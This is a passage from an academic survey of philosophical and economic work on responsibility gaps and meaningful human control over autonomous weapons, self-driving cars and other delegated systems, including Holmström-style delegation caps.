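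If the commander controls a risk, the next question is whether that risk was acceptable. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that this is the real problem with autonomous machines. Himmelreich says little about what level of risk is acceptable, and he leaves open how improbable an event can be and still belong to the outcome for which the commander is responsible. If the drone kills someone through a fault so unlikely that nobody would have thought it worth guarding against, it is doubtful that the commander took a risk that needs justifying.

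### The reserve commander

Suppose a reserve commander would have given the same order if the first commander had not. On the invented missions, the drone would then go into action 1,000 times out of 1,000 whether or not the first commander gave the order. Condition 3 therefore fails for every outcome in the table, including the last. It also fails for the 2 percent risk and for the bombing of the compound in Command 1, which looked like the clearest case of control. The reserve commander, who never gave an order, doesn't meet the conditions either. If responsibility required robust tracking control, an army could free all its commanders from responsibility by giving each of them a deputy who would issue the same orders if the commander did not.

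Himmelreich sets this problem aside by assuming an idealized army in which no two people at the same level have authority over the same thing. He notes that definitions of this kind notoriously have trouble when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. The reserve commander is not a counterexample, because Himmelreich's conditions are only sufficient for control, and the first commander might have control of some other kind. But then Himmelreich has no reply to the responsibility gap argument in any army where someone is ready to take over.

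He could try describing the outcome more narrowly, as the drone operating *on the first commander's order*. That outcome depends on the first commander, but only because the description mentions the order. Still, the narrower description suggests asking whether the commander contributed to the bombing instead of whether the commander could have prevented it.

Braham and van Hees take this approach. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, acted in a way that was a causal factor in the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. For the causal condition they use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Suppose three people lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger when two could have lifted it. No one person's help was necessary. But any two of the lifters are a sufficient set, and each is necessary for that pair to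 be sufficient, so all three helped cause the rescue.

Their example of two snipers is close to the problem of the reserve commander. Both snipers must decide at the same moment whether to shoot, and Sniper 2 is certain to do so. Both fire, and the victim dies. Sniper 1 could not have saved the victim but could have avoided being a cause of the death. Braham and van Hees measure this with the *avoidance potential* of a choice. Given what the others might feasibly do, they count the cases in which someone who makes that choice is not a cause of the outcome. Because Sniper 2 is certain to shoot, there is only one case, and the count is zero if Sniper 1 shoots and one if Sniper 1 holds fire. Sniper 1 had a better option and is therefore responsible, despite having no control over whether the victim died.

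A commander whose deputy would have given the same order is in Sniper 1's position. If the commander had refused, the bombing would still have happened, but the commander would not have been one of its causes. So the fact that someone else would have given the order does not excuse the commander for giving it.

The deputy who merely stands by raises a difficulty that Braham and van Hees discuss in a case with two assassins. The first poisons the victim in the morning. The second has decided to shoot the victim in the afternoon, but only if the first has not used the poison. The second assassin's plan is enough by itself to ensure the death, so if we apply the NESS test to plans, he counts as a cause although he never fires. Braham and van Hees find this absurd and say that in such cases we should apply the test to what people actually do. The poisoner is then a cause and the second assassin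 is not. Likewise, the first commander is a cause and the deputy is not.

In the case of the patrolling drone, the order, the drone's flight path and its mistake about the soldiers were together sufficient for the bombing of *this* column, and the flight path and the mistake would not have been sufficient without the order. On this account, the commander was therefore a cause of the particular outcome and could have avoided being one. The account would make the commander responsible for that outcome, contrary to Himmelreich, because it gives up the claim that responsibility requires control over the outcome. However, it does not directly apply to this case, because Braham and van Hees assume that people know which results follow from each combination of choices, and the commander knows only the odds.

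### When several people decide

If the first commander and the deputy both lack control, and responsibility requires control, nobody is responsible for a bombing that a human ordered. This responsibility gap would exist even if a human pilot had dropped the bomb. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, distinguish it from the gap Matthias described, in which the one who acts is not a moral agent. In the gap they describe, which other writers call a *responsibility void*, several agents decide together and none is individually responsible for the result.

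Naumov and Tao count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, they had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it. This is less demanding than Himmelreich's definition, which also requires the power to ensure the outcome. If we count only humans as agents, the commander of the patrolling drone is responsible for the bombing of the column, because the commander could have prevented it by keeping the drone on the ground.

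They illustrate the definition with the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president has to authorize a launch, and two officers must then turn keys twelve feet apart at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any one of them could have stopped the launch. But if the country is under nuclear attack and the president decides not to retaliate, nobody is responsible for that. The president could not have guaranteed a launch, because either officer might have refused to turn the key, and neither officer could have launched without the president's authorization.

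Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has already happened, a procedure for making a yes-or-no decision has no gaps of this kind if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a procedure, however events unfold, at some point one person can settle the matter either way, though who that person is may depend on the course of events. For example, suppose a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three. If she passes it on, no committee member is responsible for the majority's decision, because none of them could have guaranteed a different one. The dean is responsible, because she could have decided either way before she delegated.

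An army with a reserve commander does not meet this condition. If the first commander orders the bombing of the compound, nobody ever had the power both to ensure the bombing and to prevent it. The first commander could ensure it but could not prevent it, since the deputy could have ordered it, and the deputy could not stop an order that the first commander had given. Nobody is responsible by Naumov and Tao's definition, even if the deputy was able but unwilling to give the order. Himmelreich's assumption that commanders' areas of authority do not overlap avoids this problem by leaving each decision to deploy to one person. He assumes, in effect, the sort of structure that Naumov and Tao show to be necessary.

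Braham and van Hees avoid this void by asking about contributions, but they accept that others remain. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they describe two friends who arranged to meet but forgot to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Each place was equally likely, so neither friend could have made a missed meeting less likely by choosing differently, and neither is responsible for their failure to meet. Two commanders who have lost contact and have to guess each other's route could fail to meet in the same way.

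Voting can seem to produce voids too. Suppose three officers will approve a strike only if the target is military, the harm to civilians is proportionate and the intelligence is recent. Each officer thinks a different one of these conditions is not met. If they vote on the conditions separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the strike goes ahead although all three officers oppose it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that no individual is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any of the officers could have blocked the strike by voting against a second condition that he believed was met. They think it is reasonable to expect people to vote strategically like this. Someone who thinks officers must always report their honest judgment will side with Pettit.

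Braham and van Hees also prove that if a procedure never leaves a void, and everyone it makes responsible is always responsible for exactly the same features of the result, then one person must be able to force any outcome. Without such a dictator, a procedure can avoid voids only if responsibility is sometimes *fragmented*, so that different people answer for different aspects of what happened. They prefer this to voids, but they admit that it makes responsibility harder to assign, because people can dispute how much their own part mattered.

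A related trade-off concerns shared responsibility, as when the president and both officers are responsible for a launch. According to *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), any procedure that rules out such sharing must be an elected dictatorship. The two-key rule prevents any one person from launching the missiles, but it allows some outcomes for which three people are responsible and others for which nobody is.

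## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Himmelreich defines control in terms of whether an outcome depends on an order. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask instead whether a machine behaves as the relevant human reasons require, regardless of who launched it or how long ago.

Their theory began as an answer to a political demand. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a non-governmental organization that works on arms regulation, called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He said efforts to prohibit them should center on defining "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood credits Moyes with the phrase and notes that he and Article 36 said little about what it required. Governments, campaigners and engineers still adopted the phrase, and it is now common in writing on medicine and driverless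 cars. UN negotiators have since changed their wording.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on guidance control, which a person has when she acts from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. Fischer and Ravizza applied this idea to processes inside one person's head. But some philosophers think that a mind can extend beyond the brain into tools, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest treating an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act. The drone need not literally be part of anyone's mind, as long as the questions Fischer and Ravizza ask about a person also make sense for the commander, the drone and the equipment between them. Those questions are whether this arrangement would have done something else if there had been good reason to, and whether it is anyone's own.

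They chose this starting point partly because it leaves room for delegation. Guidance control does not require the special human power to escape ordinary causes that some philosophers think responsibility requires. A machine would lack that power, so on their view, handing it a decision might end human responsibility for the result.

### The tracking condition

Each of the two components of guidance control becomes a condition that the whole system must meet. The *tracking condition* replaces responsiveness to reasons. It requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software separate a person from the final effects.

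Like Himmelreich, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from Nozick, but they require the system's behavior to track reasons, whereas Himmelreich requires an outcome to track an order. The system's behavior also has to track facts, because a weapon can't hold fire for the sake of children it has not detected.

A system can give the right answers and still track the wrong thing. In one experiment, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. It did this by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

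Their weapon example has the same fault. As they tell it, a British naval defense system in the Falklands War classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because Britain's allies used Exocets, but the Argentinians had fired this one. The commanders' reason for shooting at a missile was that an enemy had launched it. The system did not track that reason, because it responded to the type of missile.

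Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow the unwritten conventions that people rely on in traffic, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar reading of them. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still meet the condition of tracking human reasons if engineers gave it a separate lane, because it would then never face a situation it could not handle.

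This account does not require perfect responsiveness, only reliability above a threshold that varies with what is at stake. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond to a person's distress more readily than one in a shop. Himmelreich's definition is stricter because it requires the outcome to follow the order in *all* relevantly similar situations.

### The tracing condition

The *tracing condition* replaces ownership. It requires that at least one human being involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system meets two requirements:

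- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold these effects against them, given their role.

One person has to meet both requirements of the tracing condition. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept this responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. The weapon fails the tracing condition because the programmers meet only one requirement and the commanders meet only the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that there is arguably a responsibility gap here, even though nobody has bad intentions and the weapon's limits are known.

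*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes the same split in cars that a human and a computer take turns driving. The manufacturer knows what the car cannot do, and perhaps how badly people supervise machines, but uses its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts that responsibility while overestimating the car or her own ability to take over in time.

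Tracing usually goes back to an earlier choice by the same person, such as a drunk driver's choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to a chain of people. A pilot whose collision avoidance system leaves him no way to avoid a crash may still be responsible if he failed to check the aircraft's systems before the flight. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and if they did their work badly, they may be responsible instead. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that their users can check.

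The condition also applies before anything has gone wrong. Its main purpose is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and being able to find that person afterwards is a by-product.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order these reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. The most *proximal* are an operator's immediate intentions, such as to brake or steer left, followed by the operator's plans, such as to drive home. The aims of designers and policy-makers, expressed in roads, software and traffic law, are more *distal*, and the norms and values of a society are more distal still. Distal reasons are usually earlier and more complex, and they affect what the system does only through more proximal ones. Several reasons can explain the same turn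 of the wheel, as when a driver turns right to leave the highway, leaves the highway to get home, and wants to be home early to do her job well the next day.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this ordering to diagnose a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path. The car responded very well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to reach his destination alive, and the car did not respond to that. It failed to detect the truck, and earlier in the journey it did not slow down and pull over when he failed to react to repeated warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes a car better at carrying out what people want.

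They sketch a car that follows two rules. It responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass this test, it responds to the most proximal. Lucy, who distrusts automation, is steering through thick fog toward a wreck she can't see. Her car swerves around it because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John comes to the same wreck later and would rather not stop to help. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and calls the emergency services, because the law requires drivers to help.

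Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on these rules, and they say that other policies could give drivers more freedom. But John's case shows how much their notion of control differs from the one a principal usually has in mind. His car is under human control in the sense that it carries out a law that human beings made, but it is not under John's control. Himmelreich's definition connects a particular person to a particular outcome, whereas the tracking condition describes a system, which can meet it by responding to reasons that are not the principal's. A delegate can therefore be under meaningful human control even if its principal does not control what it does.

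### Unwatched systems and idle buttons

On this view, a person can watch a machine and have the power to stop it without being in control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Wood, deny that an operator controls much just by pushing a button. If the operator pushes it by reflex when a light comes on, and can't tell a good reason for pushing from a bad one, the push doesn't make the system more responsive to reasons. The Tesla driver was on the loop and could have prevented the crash, but that did not make up for the car continuing to drive when he was no longer paying attention.

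A weapon may be under human control even when nobody is watching it. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that no human needs to take part in the attack itself if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, and so use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before a launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could shut it down at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Commanders may be unable to judge all this even if a rule makes them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the autonomous weapons of the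 time would not be under meaningful human control if they attacked unsupervised in an unpredictable environment, but that future ones might be.

### The surrendering soldiers

Himmelreich concluded that the commander controlled the risk of a wrongful bombing but not the bombing of the particular soldiers in the column. That conclusion holds whatever the commander knew or wanted, whereas on the reasons-based view the conclusion changes with the details of the case.

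Suppose the commander wants the drone to spare soldiers who surrender, but wrongly believes it can recognize them. The drone fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the most important reason in the situation. It may also fail the tracing condition if everyone who knew about the defect thought it was the commander's concern.

Suppose that the commander knows about the defect and sends the drone anyway, because it will win the battle faster. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say of a case like this that the weapon *is* under meaningful human control. It isn't responsive to the laws of war, but neither is the commander, and it responds to what the commander wants it to. The attack is a deliberate crime for which the commander is plainly culpable. On this view, two drones of identical design can kill the same soldiers in the same way while only one of them is under control.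 Himmelreich would say that the two commanders had the same control and differed in what they knew.

The verdict on the criminal commander is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that a system respond to relevant *moral* reasons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system has to track normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against an action, and not just what motivates the people in charge. On that reading, the surrender is a reason to hold fire even if the commander doesn't care about it, and the drone fails the condition. But then a commander could put a weapon outside meaningful human control just by having bad enough aims. If responsibility required this kind of control, those aims would excuse the commander.

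The same paper argues that if tracking is to help settle who is responsible, the theory must also treat reasons as agent-relative, meaning that they can hold for one person and not another, as a parent has a special reason to feed her own child. Many consequentialists deny that reasons are agent-relative. Presumably the paper's argument is that if everyone had exactly the same reasons, a system that tracked one person's reasons would track everyone's, so tracking would not single anyone out.

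A third possibility is that the drone recognizes surrender almost every time but misses it on this occasion. If it is reliable enough to pass the threshold, it was under meaningful human control when it bombed the column, but this does not mean that anyone controlled the bombing. The weapon in Sparrow's original story kills the soldiers for purposes of its own. It responds to reasons, but it is not under meaningful human control because those reasons are not human ones.

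The reasons-based view has one clear advantage over Himmelreich's definition, which has a problem when a reserve commander would have given the same order. The reserve commander doesn't affect whether the drone responds to reasons or whether the first commander understood the drone.

### Wood's thermostat and the man who fires blindly

Wood thinks that the tracking condition is too strong. He considers his office thermostat to be under his control, even though it tracks no moral reasons. If a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and will fall ill in a cold room, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason.

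Wood answers the complaint that a thermostat is too simple to count as autonomous by imagining a smarter one, which learns to sense how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and his colleague suffers. Wood insists that he had control of the thermostat throughout, even if he could only change its settings early that morning, and that he simply forgot his colleague.

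Wood's other example is a man who fires a gun blindly into the air. The man doesn't control exactly where the bullets land, but he controls the gun and is using it in a criminally negligent way. Wood argues that if we denied this, we would also have to say that a soldier loses control whenever the wind blows a bullet off course. He adds that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons, because nobody expects weapons to make decisions.

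Part of this depends on applying the condition to the device alone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio stress that responsiveness belongs to the larger system, including its human members. If Wood can turn up the heating when his colleague arrives, he and the thermostat together can respond to the colleague's illness. Likewise, a soldier who allows for the wind, and holds fire when it is too strong, forms a responsive system with the rifle, and the law expects only the soldier to weigh reasons.

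This answer does not cover the clever thermostat that nobody can adjust after the early morning. By the time of the meeting, nothing in the office can respond to the colleague's needs, but Wood still seems right that he was in control and is to blame. So a person can have a kind of control over a system that fails the tracking condition, and enough of it to be blameworthy.

The best reply is to accept this and say that the condition describes control worth having rather than control as such. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own account largely supports this reply. They compare a system that fails the tracking condition to someone acting on powerful drugs or from a phobia, whose mind causes the behavior without rationally controlling it. They also offer their conditions as requirements for designers. The case of the man with the gun fits too. He controls whether it goes off, but that would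 not have satisfied anyone who called for meaningful human control over weapons, because they wanted somebody to control who gets hit.

Such control involves more than having someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, say it should protect four kinds of responsibility. One is culpability, which is the only kind Wood's gunman shows. People should also be able to explain their decisions to one another, which a doctor cannot do if she relies on a diagnosis she doesn't understand. Officials should be able to explain their decisions to the public, and those who build and use a system should actively look out for the harm it might do.

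But this reply limits what the tracking condition can show about responsibility. If people can be to blame for what a system does even when it fails the condition, the failure does not show that nobody is responsible. The condition is then more useful for deciding which systems we should build and use than for deciding whom to hold responsible, which brings it close to the control gaps of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks. Wood could accept most of this version, since he grants that meaningful human control has value, at least as a minimum condition for using such systems.

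### A test with drivers

If designers are to use the conditions as a standard, they need a way to tell whether a system meets them. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, complains that interpretations of the concept have so far diverged. One recent experiment shows how hard meaningful human control is to measure.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a car that steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In one mode, driver and car turned the wheel together, each sensing the other's force. In the other, the car steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely. On every automated trip, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. Drivers then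 rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The researchers based most of these statements on properties that earlier work had derived from the tracking and tracing conditions, including mutual understanding between human and machine and the human's awareness of being responsible.

They predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behavior, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. This result (p = 0.001) would survive a standard correction for testing 15 predictions at once. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the danger tended to feel *more* in control. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university. The researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their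 method, not as findings about drivers in general.

Even the confirmed link is not evidence of tracking. The car followed a recorded path without adapting to anyone, so it could not have understood its driver. George and colleagues point out that carefully tuned steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore score well on such a questionnaire with a car that responds to none of its driver's reasons.

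Tracing is even harder to observe. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) concludes that driving records can reveal some aspects of tracking but that nobody can infer tracing from behavior alone. One of the propositions he defended with this dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially dangerous. Some of the simulator drivers similarly reported feeling more responsible when they distrusted the car and less responsible on quiet, straight roads. If Suryana is right, the two conditions are in tension, because a car that reliably tracks its driver's wish to arrive safely gives her less and less cause to feel responsible for it.

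## Control by handing over a decision and setting its limits

People often hand over a task because they want more control over how it turns out. Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, points out that we introduce software and robots to improve our control over a task, and then fear that they are taking control away from us. He writes that "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it" (quoted in van de Poel and Sand, 2023, *Responsibility beyond Control*), because he thinks software controls many things, including cars, better than we do.

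The apparent paradox goes away once we specify what each kind of control applies to. A person who sends a parcel by courier gives up control over the route and gets more control over when the parcel arrives. In the same way, a principal can lose direct control over the steps of a task and gain control over its result. *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, an earlier paper (Di Nucci 2014), argues that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and that the hard part is working out how far we can sustainably delegate to them. Economists have a simple model of this problem, though they devised it for human delegates.

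### What a limit is worth

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the model to a 1977 work by the economist Bengt Holmström. In it, a principal has a delegate who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. Giving him discretion puts his knowledge to use but also lets him slant the decision toward what he wants. The principal cannot pay him to choose differently, so she can only decide which choices to allow.

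*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm entering a new market. The local manager knows how much the firm should invest, but he prefers to invest more because he would like to build an empire. Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 on some scale, and the manager always prefers to invest *b* more than that. The head office's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

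If the head office decides alone, its best choice is to invest 1/2, which gives an expected loss of 1/12. If it lets the manager choose freely, he always invests *b* too much, and the loss is *b*². It can also let him choose any amount up to a cap, and Holmström proved that this kind of arrangement is the best in this setting.

The cap matters only when the manager wants to exceed it, and he then invests exactly the cap. The best cap is therefore the amount the head office would choose if it knew only that the manager wanted to exceed the cap. With *b* = 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, the manager reaches the cap whenever the right amount is above 0.8. The right amount in those cases averages 0.9, so 0.9 is the best cap. In general, the best cap is 1 − *b*, and the expected loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

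| Arrangement | Expected loss if *b* = 0.1 | Expected loss if *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The head office decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The manager chooses freely | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| The manager chooses up to the best cap | 0.0087 (cap of 0.9) | 0.075 (cap of 0.6) |

When the manager's bias is small, delegating provides most of the benefit and the cap adds a little. When the bias is large, delegating without a cap is worse than an uninformed guess, and delegating with one is slightly better than guessing. But the manager then chooses freely only when the right amount is below 0.2. He invests 0.6 in the other four-fifths of cases, so the head office has made most of the decisions in advance. Kleiner (2022) notes in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* that delegating a single decision of this kind has no value once *b* reaches 1/2. Kleiner also says that economists have used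 results like Holmström's to explain why managers have spending caps and why trade agreements specify maximum tariffs.

The calculation is the same whatever the reason the manager invests too much. A program with no preferences that always overestimated the right amount by 0.1 would cost the firm the same amount and require the same cap.

A cap of 0.9 also prevents some investments that both the manager and the head office would want, such as when the right amount is 0.95. Kleiner explains that the head office keeps the cap anyway because the manager would use a higher one too often. The head office can sometimes do better by limiting several decisions together. Suppose the manager makes two unrelated investments and his bias in each is 2/3. Separate caps would leave him no useful discretion, but the head office can fix the total and let him divide it. He can then use his knowledge to choose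 the division without being able to increase the total.

The figures in the table assume that the head office knows how likely each case is. He and colleagues ask what it should do if it doesn't know and judges each rule by its worst case. If *b* is 1/2 or less, no fixed rule can bring the worst loss below *b*², so letting the manager choose freely is as good as any. If *b* is larger, the best fixed rule is to invest 1/2 regardless. With *b* = 0.4, the worst-case loss is 0.16 for free delegation and 0.25 for investing 1/2 regardless, which reverses their order in the table.

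The head office can improve on this by setting the limits partly at random. When *b* is 1/2, it might require an investment of 1/4 one time in three and otherwise let the manager choose any amount from 1/2 to 1. This lowers the worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16. The best rule He and colleagues find always allows one low default amount and excludes the amounts just above it. Above this gap, it may also allow a range of amounts, with limits drawn at random. Because of the gap, the manager invests more than the default only when the case for doing so is strong.

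Gaps in the set of permitted decisions can also lead a delegate to become better informed. Ball and Gao consider a delegate who has to work to find out which decision is right. If his bias is small enough, the principal does best to forbid decisions close to the one the delegate would make uninformed, so that the delegate has more to gain from finding out.

### Control or only a good result?

With a bias of 0.1, capped delegation cuts the head office's expected loss by about nine-tenths. Di Nucci would presumably call this an increase in control, but economists often use the word the opposite way. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They say that giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative but means "a loss of control for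 the principal".

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares delegating a decision with asking the better-informed person for advice. The principal gets a better result by delegating unless her interests and the other person's conflict too much relative to how uncertain she is. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing control by delegating and losing information by asking for advice.

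People seem to care about control apart from results. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which people gave up expected earnings to keep the right to decide. These experiments suggest that better results will not always satisfy a principal who cares about control. They don't show what control is, since people might simply enjoy deciding.

Someone doesn't control an outcome just because it matches what they want. A tenant whose landlord happens to keep the building at exactly the temperature she likes doesn't control the temperature, because she couldn't have a cooler room if she wanted one. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel and Sand quote, makes a related point about responsibility for a future outcome. It is not enough that the outcome occurs. The responsible person must have "seen to it", which involves being satisfied that some process will bring it about,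 checking from time to time that the process is working, and changing or replacing it if it isn't. Unlike the tenant, a principal who chooses and supervises a good delegate does all of this, even though the delegate carries out the task.

The same test shows what the head office controls. Suppose it becomes more cautious and wants every investment to be 0.2 lower. The manager follows his own preferences, so he will invest the same amounts as before unless the rules change. The head office doesn't control the particular amounts, but it can respond by lowering the cap from 0.9, which was the best level before, to 0.5, which is the best level now. It also controls the chance of an extravagant investment. Without a cap, a manager with a bias of 0.1 would invest more than 0.9 in one case in five, and with a cap of 0.9 he never does. The commander of the patrolling drone has the same sort of control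 over risk.

Many machines are better delegates than the manager in this respect, because their owners can change what they are set to do. If someone resets a thermostat, the temperature changes to match. The result fits the user's aim because the user chose the setting, and it would have fitted a different aim if the user had had one. Here Di Nucci seems right to call the improvement a gain in control. If a machine merely happens to do what its user would like, and the user can neither redirect it nor choose another, the user gets a good result without gaining control.

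Dessein finds that a principal who delegates a decision is typically worse off keeping a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. His model assumes delegates have their own interests, so the finding may not apply to a machine that has none. But it is a reason not to assume that an extra chance to intervene must improve the result.

### Limits on a weapon that nobody watches

In a paper that appeared online in November 2025, Wood argues that people can control a weapon even when they can't intervene after launch, by limiting beforehand what it can do.

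Some limits are physical. A weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-story building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Engineers can also program a weapon to switch itself off an hour after launch, which it will do unless it malfunctions. People can further limit where and when they use the weapon, and set the profile that an object must match before the weapon attacks it.

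Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar and senses sound and ground vibrations. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or large farm machinery. He thinks a commander can work around this defect by keeping the weapon away from farmland and building sites or launching it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out.

Suppose the weapon attacks every heavy vehicle it meets, and that it would meet 60 tanks and 40 tractors by day, but 50 tanks and one tractor by night. Farmers would be the target of 40% of its attacks by day and about 2% at night. By limiting it to night, the commander keeps it out of the situations in which it would make most of its mistakes, even though it is no better at recognizing tractors then. A spending cap leaves the manager in every situation but removes some of his options, and target profiles are more like caps.

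Commanders can make the profile stricter by requiring several sensors to agree, by raising the confidence needed for an attack, or by loading a list of markings that identify what the weapon must not attack. As with caps, a profile can be too strict. Wood mentions that tanks crossing soft ground may cause almost no vibration, so a weapon that needed confirmation from its vibration sensor would attack hardly anything there. The commander might sensibly turn that sensor off.

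Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful human control requires humans only in the policy loop. If a soldier wants to destroy every armored vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do this, each of its attacks on an armored vehicle accords with the soldier's will. Wood says the weapon was still under control if it also hits a bulldozer, because the soldier knew of the risk and took precautions. He compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

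Wood and Di Nucci therefore defend delegation in nearly opposite terms. Di Nucci holds that we give up control over the process to gain control over the result. Wood says that "we can never have full control over outcomes", only potentially over the actions and processes we set going. The anti-tank example supports a position between the two. The commander controls more than the launch, because choosing night over day changes both what the weapon could hit and how likely it is to hit a farmer, but does not control which vehicles it hits.

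### Extending and offloading the will

Wood calls a machine *will-extending* if a person decides what to do and uses the machine to do it, knowing enough about the machine to foresee roughly what will happen. A machine is *will-offloading* if the person lets its output replace a decision. His main example of will-offloading is software that sorts through intelligence and recommends targets to soldiers, who then approve or reject them.

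This software is in one way under tighter control than the anti-tank weapon, because a human makes the final choice about every strike. Wood thinks it may be under less. The software makes its recommendation before the human has considered the strike, which shapes how they then think about it. People tend to trust automated advice too readily and to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. If they simply defer to the software, they function only as parts of the system, even though no strike happens without their approval.

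In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such an operator has formal authority over the strike but little real authority. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, describe a similar arrangement in companies, called informal delegation, in which a manager keeps the right to decide but usually rubber-stamps what an employee suggests. Steve Jobs, at the other extreme, once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Jobs could use his right to decide because he paid close attention to the design process, which an operator with a few seconds for each target can't do.

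But rubber-stamping can be a considered choice. In models like Aghion and Tirole's, a manager may choose to stay uninformed so that the employee expects his ideas to be accepted and works harder on them. Similarly, someone might test a program, find that its judgments are better than her own, and decide to follow its advice. She has then chosen a policy, much as the commander of the anti-tank weapon did.

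Wood considers a version of this objection. The officers who set up the recommendation software choose its parameters and have their staff act on the results, which seems very similar to launching a weapon within limits. He replies that people who launch a weapon must think through the whole situation beforehand, because they know they will soon be unable to change what happens. They ought to do this, but they may not. A commander who sends the anti-tank weapon to D-14 only because a program suggested D-14 has offloaded the decision too.

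So the distinction is between ways of using machines more than between kinds of machine. Wood partly accepts this, since he says design and training affect whether a recommendation system improves its user's judgment or replaces it. But then a weapon does not count as will-extending just because someone set its limits, since it also matters how that person arrived at them.

### Control over individual attacks

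Many campaigners would say that even carefully chosen limits are not enough. Article 36 demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Wood, said in 2016 that humans should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could effectively guarantee this. A commander who chooses a grid square and a time seems to control the operation but leave the individual attacks to the weapon.

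Wood calls this demand a disguised ban, which is a weak objection to an organization that openly wants one. His better argument is that the demand would prohibit too much. Ships and vehicles already carry defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, often without a human in or on the loop, and some defenses against cyberattacks have to act faster than anyone could supervise. Some ordinary weapons scatter many small warheads over an area, and if each warhead's impact is a separate attack, nobody controls those individual attacks either.

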